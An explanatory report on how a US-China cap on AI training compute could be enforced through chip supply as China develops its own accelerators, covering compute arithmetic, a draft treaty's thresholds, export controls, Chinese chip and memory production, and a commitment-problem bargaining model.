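# Enforcing AI compute limits after a rival can make its own chips

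## Compute limits and the role of chip supply

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Researchers measure it as the total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations), or as the number of chips in use. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. Nvidia's H100 is the best known, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese line. Because accelerators differ widely in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance.

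A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the size of training runs, the stock of accelerators or their production. People who propose one mostly fear that AI systems will slip out of human control, or that a race to build them will push rival states towards war. The United States and China matter most because most frontier development happens there. They have no such agreement, so every description of how one would work is a proposal or an inference. The United States and its allies control most of the world's advanced chips and the machines that make them, so they could enforce a limit by cutting off China's supply if it broke the agreement. But China is working to make its own chips, and the threat of a cutoff weakens as it succeeds.

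### What a limit can cap

AI progress also depends on algorithms and data, but those are hard to ration because anyone can copy a file and send it across a border in seconds. Accelerators are physical objects that few firms can make, and running large numbers of them takes buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and frontier development takes thousands of these chips.

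Simple arithmetic connects the chips to the operations:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have been running can therefore put an upper bound on the compute used in any training run there without reading the code.

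A limit on training runs restricts the activity people worry about and leaves accelerators free for other work. It is also the hardest limit to check, because inspectors must establish whether accelerators are training new models or serving existing ones. A limit on the stock of accelerators requires only a count, but it restricts harmless uses along with dangerous ones. The count will also miss undeclared accelerators and data centres that inspectors have not found. A limit on production makes counting easiest, because there are only a small number of factories to monitor, but it does not affect accelerators that have already been made.

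A fixed limit becomes less effective over time, whichever quantity states choose to cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a system that once took 2.7 × 10^25. States would have to lower the limit or restrain research as well.

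### The supply chain

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei design accelerators, mostly with specialised software from a few American and European suppliers. Nvidia has no advanced factory of its own, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most of the world's leading accelerators. SMIC is the most advanced foundry in mainland China.

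Chipmakers build billions of transistors on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light, and ASML competes with the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon to make them.

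A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC also leads in the last step, advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring.

The chip supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so Washington cannot cut off a rival's supply alone. Under its foreign direct product rules, the US government claims authority over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Chipmaking equipment is harder to control because other governments have their own firms' interests to consider. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentions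 proposals in the US Senate to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that the two countries do not yet fully match them.

### Chips as reward and as penalty

Here, the supplier state is the one that controls, alone or with allies, chips or chipmaking equipment the other side needs. The rival depends on these supplies now but expects to need them less in the future. Supply leverage is the influence the supplier state gains from being able to grant or withhold those supplies.

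It can use that influence as an inducement, selling chips for as long as the rival keeps to the limit, or as a sanction, stopping sales once the rival breaks it. Both work only if supply depends on the rival's conduct. A supplier state that refuses to sell whatever the rival does can no longer threaten to stop sales. Chips already delivered keep working after a cutoff, so the penalty falls mainly on growth and replacement and takes time to have an effect.

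Current American policy does not tie chip supply to compliance with a compute limit. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the Commerce Department, has widened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls limit China's compute, but China never agreed to that limit and cannot get the controls lifted by training smaller models.

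Washington does license some chip sales to China. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the best processor Chinese buyers can get under these licenses is Nvidia's H200. The article reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of a "paucity of orders" for it, which he attributes to China's effort to build its own chips. If he is right, access to American chips is already becoming a weaker inducement. But the H200 is less capable than the chips the United States still withholds, and Chinese companies have been renting American chips in other countries, so orders may be weak only because the offer was poor.

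Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that at the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would be rented from overseas data centres and another 7% would come from smuggled chips. If that is right, Washington could still try to deny China the foreign hardware behind close to two fifths of its advanced compute, not counting any legal imports.

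China can also withhold supplies. On 24 November 2026 it extended a pause on its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment, but it could reimpose them. A supplier state that cuts off chips therefore risks losing access to other supplies in return.

### The design of a full agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty. It aims to prevent AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its initial Executive Council, which could later admit others. Neither country could achieve this alone. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese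 company would catch up in about six months.

The draft treaty sets two thresholds for training. It prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and developers could proceed freely below 10^22. The thresholds are low enough that the treaty would prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate the paper uses. The paper's justification for this caution is that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

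To make the thresholds checkable, the coalition would find existing accelerators, track new ones from the factory and gather both into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply records with intelligence work, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections rather than relying on states to declare their chips, since each side would assume the other was hiding some. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside the monitored facilities.

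At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the Strict Threshold, so a small unmonitored cluster poses little danger of crossing it. The same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. The cap on cluster size therefore protects the upper threshold far better than the lower one, and detecting small runs requires other evidence. Algorithmic progress would make those runs matter more each year, which is one reason the treaty would also restrict research.

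Chip supply plays a limited role in enforcement. The authors would apply export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment mainly to states outside the agreement. If someone is found building superintelligence, coalition members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. But the plan for tracking new chips depends on a concentrated supply chain, and the authors warn that its bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer states delay.

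The proposal also keeps existing chips so that people can go on using present-day AI. This shortens the time a state would need for breakout, which means exceeding the limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. The proposal estimates that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories. It relies on strong verification and on the will to act on the findings. It acknowledges that the will to sign any agreement does not yet exist, and suggests starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

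### Talks and controls at the end of 2026

Governments have got as far as talking about risks. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up what the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The two sides also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government's statement is almost identical but uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither text mentions a ceiling on compute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA, thought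 these modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention the chip dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The incident mechanism was still agreed only in principle, and its scope was unclear. Bessent later said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this.

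Trump had told the other APEC leaders that same day, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He also called for care in managing the technology's "bad elements", which leaves room for the incident channel, but his remarks are hard to reconcile with a treaty that caps training runs.

Also on 19 November, a new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Earlier controls covered shipments of hardware but let Chinese companies rent the same hardware abroad. According to The National Law Review (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also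 covers companies from other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, and sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally also need one.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 750 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, that many chips could reach Scher and colleagues' Strict Threshold in about 39 days. The American rule therefore requires no license for computing on a scale that the draft treaty would put under constant inspection. The rule has a different purpose from the treaty, since BIS wants to deny a competitor the largest clusters and would not cap American training.

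China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures, but then refrained from imposing them. The leaders' next chance to meet is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. According to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*, Trump said in early December that China would be represented there in some way, but did not say by whom.

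For now, the United States can tighten or relax China's access to AI chips, which China wants. Bessent believes that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". But a compute limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose might have to last for decades, and in that time China may become able to make enough good accelerators at home. If a chip cutoff no longer hurt China, it is unclear what would enforce the limit.

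## What chip self-sufficiency means and what dependence remains

A country is self-sufficient in chips when it can make enough adequate AI accelerators at home that losing foreign supply would no longer change its policy. Self-sufficiency comes in degrees, and claims about China's progress can refer to any of four things: Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market, total output, performance per chip, or the ability to run a production line without foreign inputs. China does much better on market share than on the other three.

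Whether Chinese chips are good enough is partly a political choice. Mint quotes Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, as saying "We can't be at the mercy of others forever". He would accept somewhat weaker chips in return for a reliable supply. If Beijing agrees with him, a cutoff could stop influencing its policy well before Chinese accelerators match Nvidia's.

### The home market

Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to hold 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Mint. TrendForce, a Taipei research firm, expects a faster change, with the foreign share of China's AI server market falling from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). IDC, another research firm, found that Nvidia alone still had 34% of the market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped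 678,000 accelerators in China in those months and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. The three firms define the market differently, but all see Chinese suppliers gaining.

Chinese chipmakers can gain market share even when buyers cannot get enough chips. American controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese suppliers win customers who would have preferred to buy elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei recently raised the price of one accelerator by 60% and cannot make enough to meet demand.

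Market shares also classify chips by designer, regardless of who made them. The Ascend 910C was Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025. According to a teardown cited by the research organisation Epoch AI, its processor dies (the silicon that does the calculating) came from TSMC in Taiwan, and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from South Korea.

### Output and performance

In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) puts Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, against 6.89 million for the United States. The B300 is a recent Nvidia accelerator, about 3.8 times as fast as an H100. Both figures come from the Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Its American total covers all chips designed by US companies, the vast majority of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The 6.89 million therefore measures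 what American firms can obtain from an allied supply chain. The United States would not be self-sufficient either if that meant making its chips at home.

The Chinese range covers only Huawei. The low figure is a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the high figure is a forecast from Bloomberg. IFP adds 50% for other Chinese chip designers, which brings China to about 2.4% of the American total.

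Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with about 606,000 at the top of IFP's range. Epoch AI's figure is still less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia. About 510,000 of the Ascend chips would need foreign HBM from stockpiles or smugglers. Most of those are 910Cs, which are faster than Huawei's newer model, so the chips with foreign memory would provide more than two fifths of Huawei's compute on Epoch AI's figures.

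Huawei makes the newer model, the Ascend 950, in two versions. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits processing a user's request. The 950DT has HBM and suits training and generating answers. The 950DT is about half as fast on 8-bit calculations as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. According to Epoch AI, Huawei probably accepted the lower speed of a smaller die to get more working chips from each wafer, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

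Huawei has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. According to specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, it would match Nvidia's H100 on 8-bit calculations and have more memory bandwidth than a B300. But Nvidia's next accelerator is due first and should be almost nine times as fast as the 960DT on 4-bit training calculations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that the gap between the best American and Huawei chips will widen from about five times to seventeen times by 2027.

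Huawei partly makes up for low performance per chip by linking more chips together. Its largest design for the 950 links 8,192 chips, though the system it showed in July 2026 had 1,024. Large clusters of weak chips use more power and spend more time moving data between chips, but they can still do large training runs. Weak chips therefore make exceeding a compute limit more expensive but don't prevent it.

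Software is another constraint. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mostly to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei now reports good results from training tests on the 950DT and expects many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027. If they do, that will be stronger evidence of independence than a rising market share.

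A country can be far behind Nvidia, the benchmark in all these comparisons, and still have enough compute to break an agreement. If an Ascend 950DT is half as fast as an H100 and achieves only 20% of its peak speed, 4,000 of them would need 29 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made memory alone could be enough for 240,000 of these chips in 2026. China therefore already has enough chips to break a limit that low, and a cutoff could only punish China after a violation. Breaking a limit near the current frontier would take far more chips, so a cutoff could do more to hold a violator back.

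### Factories and memory

SMIC, the main manufacturer of Huawei's processors, has been adding capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. (Terms like "7 nm" name generations of chipmaking, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies, and concluded that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck.

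Yield, the share of chips that work, is less certain. IFP cites 2025 estimates of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips and probably 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In November 2026, Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, still described SMIC's yields on advanced chips as low, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*. He gave no figure, and he represents a government with a stake in the comparison. Huawei says its production capacity falls short of domestic demand.

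Memory is the tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and that the stockpile will run out in 2026. Chinese AI chip output will then depend on smuggled HBM and on HBM made by Chinese firms, above all CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer.

CXMT is still at an early stage with HBM. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT's plan to mass-produce HBM3, an older generation, kept slipping. CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that by October CXMT was preparing limited output of the newer HBM3E. According to the article, only 20% to 30% of the stacks met specification, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and their performance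 was closer to that of SK Hynix's HBM3.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. That casts some doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not disclose who makes it, so outsiders cannot easily check.

Even so, Chinese output could become large in absolute terms. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions about memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. That would still be well behind Nvidia, but it would be between half and four fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

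### What the factories still import

The Chinese chip designer MetaX says that its C600 accelerator, in mass production since May 2026, uses an entirely domestic manufacturing process (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). But a process that takes place entirely in China can still depend on foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals. These are residual dependencies, foreign inputs that a country still needs after it makes its own chips.

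ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China, so China has no stock of them and no supply to lose, though the suppliers could offer to sell them as a reward. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, partly with components from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines. The prototype produces extreme ultraviolet light but had not made working chips at the time of the report. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

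The optics and the light source are difficult to copy. ASML uses mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, and Chinese alternatives are less accurate. A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt light source but needs three to five more years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. An early ASML production series reached 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for high-volume manufacturing.

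**Deep ultraviolet lithography.** SMIC instead uses immersion machines, which project deep ultraviolet light through water. To get finer patterns, SMIC exposes the same layer of a chip several times, which costs more and lowers the yield. ASML dominates the market for these machines, and Chinese factories are thought to run more than 300 of its deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch outlet IO+ reports in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that CXMT and YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, have stored enough machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore take years to slow those two companies.

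China has also begun making its own immersion machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. These machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. At 20 a year, China would need 15 years to build as many machines as it has bought from ASML. But it could speed up production, and it would need far fewer machines to protect only its AI chip production.

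**Servicing and spare parts.** Lithography machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts, and ASML provides both. IO+ reports that without this maintenance, yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. That estimate may be too short, because the factories could also take parts from idle machines or learn to make them. It is unclear how many parts they have in reserve.

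Such estimates are uncertain. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that advanced machines might become inoperable by 2025 if Dutch licences lapsed. ASML was still servicing machines in China in 2026, so the effect of fully withdrawing service has not yet been observed.

The United States already bars the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, from selling it to China. Chinese firms saw the ban coming and stocked up, so its full effect is arriving about two years later. The Chinese memory maker CXMT could make HBM3E in volume in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. If it does, foreign memory will still be better, but China will no longer need it to make useful accelerators.

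**Design software.** The American firms Synopsys and Cadence, along with Siemens's US-based software business, supply most of the programs engineers use to lay out and check advanced chips. After a cutoff, factories could still make existing designs, but new designs would take longer as licences expired and updates stopped, though Chinese engineers might keep using old copies. Washington restricted sales of this software to China in May 2025 but lifted the restriction about six weeks later as part of a trade truce, before it was clear how long Chinese designers could manage without it. Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for designs at 14 nm and above, which leaves tools for the densest chips as the main gap.

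**Photoresists.** Photoresist is the light-sensitive liquid that takes the pattern in lithography. Japanese firms, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, make most of the advanced kinds. Photoresist usually keeps for less than a year, so a factory cannot stockpile several years' supply, and a complete cutoff would probably affect production within months. Chinese firms make simpler kinds, but a factory has to test any substitute at length before using it on an advanced line.

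Experience suggests that a determined buyer can adapt to export controls. When Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea in 2019, South Korean chipmakers kept their factories running with licensed imports, stockpiles and new suppliers. However, Japan never cut off supply completely, and South Korea could buy from other friendly countries.

Huawei is also becoming more dependent on foreign chip-stacking machines. It plans to get around its lack of extreme ultraviolet machines by stacking layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, and to use this method in Ascend chips from 2030. The machines that bond the layers come mainly from EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands, and export controls do not cover them, according to Epoch AI. China accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last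 quarter. Chinese firms may be stockpiling, and the toolmaker Naura has presented a Chinese alternative.

### What could still support a threat

China does not receive extreme ultraviolet machines, so no one can threaten to cut them off. The same is true of HBM unless Washington first allows sales again. Once Chinese factories can make adequate accelerators, the strongest threat involving inputs China still receives looks like withholding service for deep ultraviolet machines. China has hundreds of machines that need this service, and its own replacements are few and unproven. Cutting off photoresist could have a faster effect, but smuggling photoresist is easier than secretly getting regular service from trained engineers. Stacking tools may matter more after 2030 if LogicFolding works and China still lacks working bonding machines of its own.

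A servicing cutoff would also affect much more than AI. SMIC earned 40.6% of its wafer revenue from consumer electronics in the third quarter of 2026 and 19.3% from industry and cars, according to 世界新聞網's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. This wider damage could make the threat effective even if China had plenty of accelerators. But it would also make retaliation more likely, and a supplier state might hesitate to cause it over one prohibited training run.

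The threat also would not stop a breakout, because chip yields would take a year or more to fall and accelerators already in data centres would keep working. A violator that needed only a few months of training could finish before its chip yields fell. The threat would work better against a state that planned to exceed the limit for years and needed a steady supply of new chips.

The supplier states would have to act together, and they currently disagree. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would originally have banned sales of immersion machines to China. It would also have cut off most servicing and spare parts for SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before Washington extended its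 own to their companies. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* reports that a House committee approved a narrower version, but neither chamber had passed it by mid-October. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

The Netherlands matters most because ASML controls the servicing. China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company estimates that a full servicing ban could cut its total revenue by 14% to 15%. The Dutch government might find it easier to accept a threat tied to a compute limit than the MATCH Act, because ASML would keep servicing Chinese machines unless China broke the limit. But it would have to agree beforehand on who decides whether China has broken the limit.

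Japan would need to make the same commitment for photoresist and for its own toolmakers, which could otherwise take over some of the lost business. South Korea would have to keep HBM out of China as long as Chinese memory remained inferior, although Samsung and SK Hynix have some of their biggest factories in China and are exposed to retaliation. Taiwan would mainly need to stop hidden orders. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, and Feith warns that the rules may still let Chinese firms order advanced chips from foreign foundries.

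IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that new Chinese decrees threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. An agreement could reduce the risk of such penalties if China accepted the cutoff terms when it signed.

### Forecasts of independence

| Milestone | Forecast date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT makes HBM3E in volume | 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
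| China's extreme ultraviolet prototype makes working chips | 2028 (official target) or 2030 (people close to the project) | Jacobs |
| Chinese firms hold 86% of the home market | 2030 | Morgan Stanley, cited by Mint |
| Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines become available to SMIC | Probably after 2030 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei catches up with Nvidia | Unlikely by 2030 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's stacked chips match the density of a 1.4 nm process | 2031 (Huawei's aim) | Epoch AI |
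| Chinese immersion machines gain a meaningful market share | Unlikely before 2035 | An analyst cited by IFP |

The dates differ mostly because they refer to different milestones. A working prototype can come many years before reliable mass production. ASML sold its first immersion machines in 2003, but TSMC began 7 nm production, using much better immersion machines, only in 2018. China may move faster because it can study finished machines and hire people who built them. Its first immersion machines went into production less than a year after IFP published the pessimistic forecast, but there are only five and they need more testing, so they do not refute the forecast.

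Forecasters also have different interests. IFP and Feith want tighter export controls, and low estimates of Chinese output support their claim that controls work. ASML wants to keep selling to China and says restrictions would only speed up Chinese alternatives. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, the industry commentator Xiang Ligang says the gap with the leading countries "is no longer wide". He cites the mass production of Chinese lithography equipment as evidence, but does not say how well the equipment performs.

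None of these forecasts gives a date for a production line that needs nothing from abroad. If the Chinese immersion machines pass their tests and output keeps growing, SMIC might be able to run its AI chip lines without ASML by the early 2030s. If the Chinese machines prove unreliable, the threat to stop servicing ASML's machines could remain useful beyond 2035.

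## Why an expected shift in power weakens a bargain made today

A chip cutoff might keep hurting China into the 2030s. But a state that expects to escape a threat can sign an agreement now and drop it later, and the other side can foresee this before signing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now to keep it.

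The theory comes from research on the causes of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should always be a peaceful settlement that both states prefer to fighting. States can miss that settlement because they hide their strength and misjudge each other. Even when they know everything about each other, a settlement that both prefer today can fail if one of them will be able to demand better terms tomorrow, because no authority above states enforces their agreements.

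Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and this fear did not depend on expecting a Russian attack. A stronger Russia could force Germany's ally Austria-Hungary to give way in the Balkans. Russia might have gained by promising restraint if that removed Germany's motive for war, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it alone caused the war.

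Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same problem in models of coups, civil wars and ordinary party politics. In one model, a government of the poor majority faces an economic crisis, during which the rich could mount a coup. The government wants to buy them off with low taxes, but even a year of zero taxes would not be enough, so it has to promise low taxes for years to come. The rich know that they will no longer be able to threaten a coup once the economy recovers, and that the government could then break its promise, so they launch the coup during the crisis. In another model, a party that seldom wins office protects its policy with procedures that the next government cannot easily undo, even though they make the policy work worse.

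While it is still strong, a supplier state could also refuse a deal, keep its controls tight and try to turn its current lead in AI into a lasting advantage. The rival could not easily persuade it to accept a deal instead, because the rival cannot deliver decades of restraint up front.

### A two-period example

Suppose a supplier state and its rival divide benefits worth 1 in each of two periods. The benefits stand for whatever both states want, such as security and income from AI, and both value later benefits as much as present ones.

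The supplier could break off now and secure 0.7 in both periods, with a one-time loss of 0.1, for a total of 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, the rival can give it at most 1, the full amount, in the first period. By the second period the rival makes its own chips, so breaking off would get the supplier only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the rival has no reason to leave it more than that. Waiting is worth at most 1.2, so the supplier breaks off now.

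Breaking off leaves both sides worse off than a steady split of 0.7 to 0.3, which would have given the supplier 1.4 and the rival 0.6 over the two periods. If the rival also loses 0.1 from the break, it ends up with 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the supplier with 1.3, a total of 1.8 out of a possible 2. But the steady split requires the rival to accept 0.3 in the second period, and the supplier cannot believe a promise to do so because the rival could then hold out for 0.8.

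If the supplier could still secure 0.5 in the second period, its fallback would be 0.4, waiting would be worth up to 1.4, and a deal would be possible. The supplier would still know when signing that its terms will get worse. For a compute limit, worse terms could mean a higher ceiling or none at all, so such a deal does not guarantee that the limit lasts.

The example follows Fearon in letting the rising side set the later terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes only that neither side will accept less than it could secure by itself. On that assumption, a rival that could secure 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in the second period might credibly leave the supplier 0.4, twice as much as before. Powell's condition for bargaining to fail is:

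δR(t+1) − R(t) > B − [R(t) + S(t)]

R(t) and S(t) are the totals that the rival and the supplier could each secure by breaking off at time t. B is the present value of everything there is to divide, and δ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of benefits that come a period later. The left side measures how much the rival's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two gain together by not breaking off. When power shifts by more than the surplus, the rival cannot credibly promise enough to satisfy the supplier.

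In the example, the surplus is 2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The table shows the most the supplier could get by waiting under each assumption about the second period. If the supplier breaks off now, it always gets 1.3.

| Share the supplier could secure later | Waiting, if the rival sets the later terms | Waiting, if the rival leaves all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
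| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

When the later share is 0.3, whether a deal exists depends on how the two sides would bargain in the second period. When it is 0.1, no deal exists however they would bargain.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell also considers a case where the odds of winning a war change once and permanently, and both states care a great deal about the future. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, bargaining in that case fails once the odds shift by more than about 11 percentage points. A decline in supply leverage that would exceed the surplus in one jump might stay within it at every step if it happened slowly. Chinese chipmakers' output has grown year by year, which gives the two sides time to adjust terms. A domestic replacement for foreign lithography machines could arrive more suddenly.

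### The argument applied to chips

Applied to a compute limit, the argument has five premises:

1. The rival's dependence on foreign chips gives it a reason to comply now.
2. That dependence will end during the life of the agreement.
3. Both sides know this when they negotiate.
4. Nobody will be able to hold the rival to its word afterwards.
5. The rival will then prefer to exceed the limit.

If all five assumptions are true, the supplier state should not expect the limit to outlast its leverage. But all five are open to doubt. The last, for example, may be false because a rival can have its own reasons for restraint.

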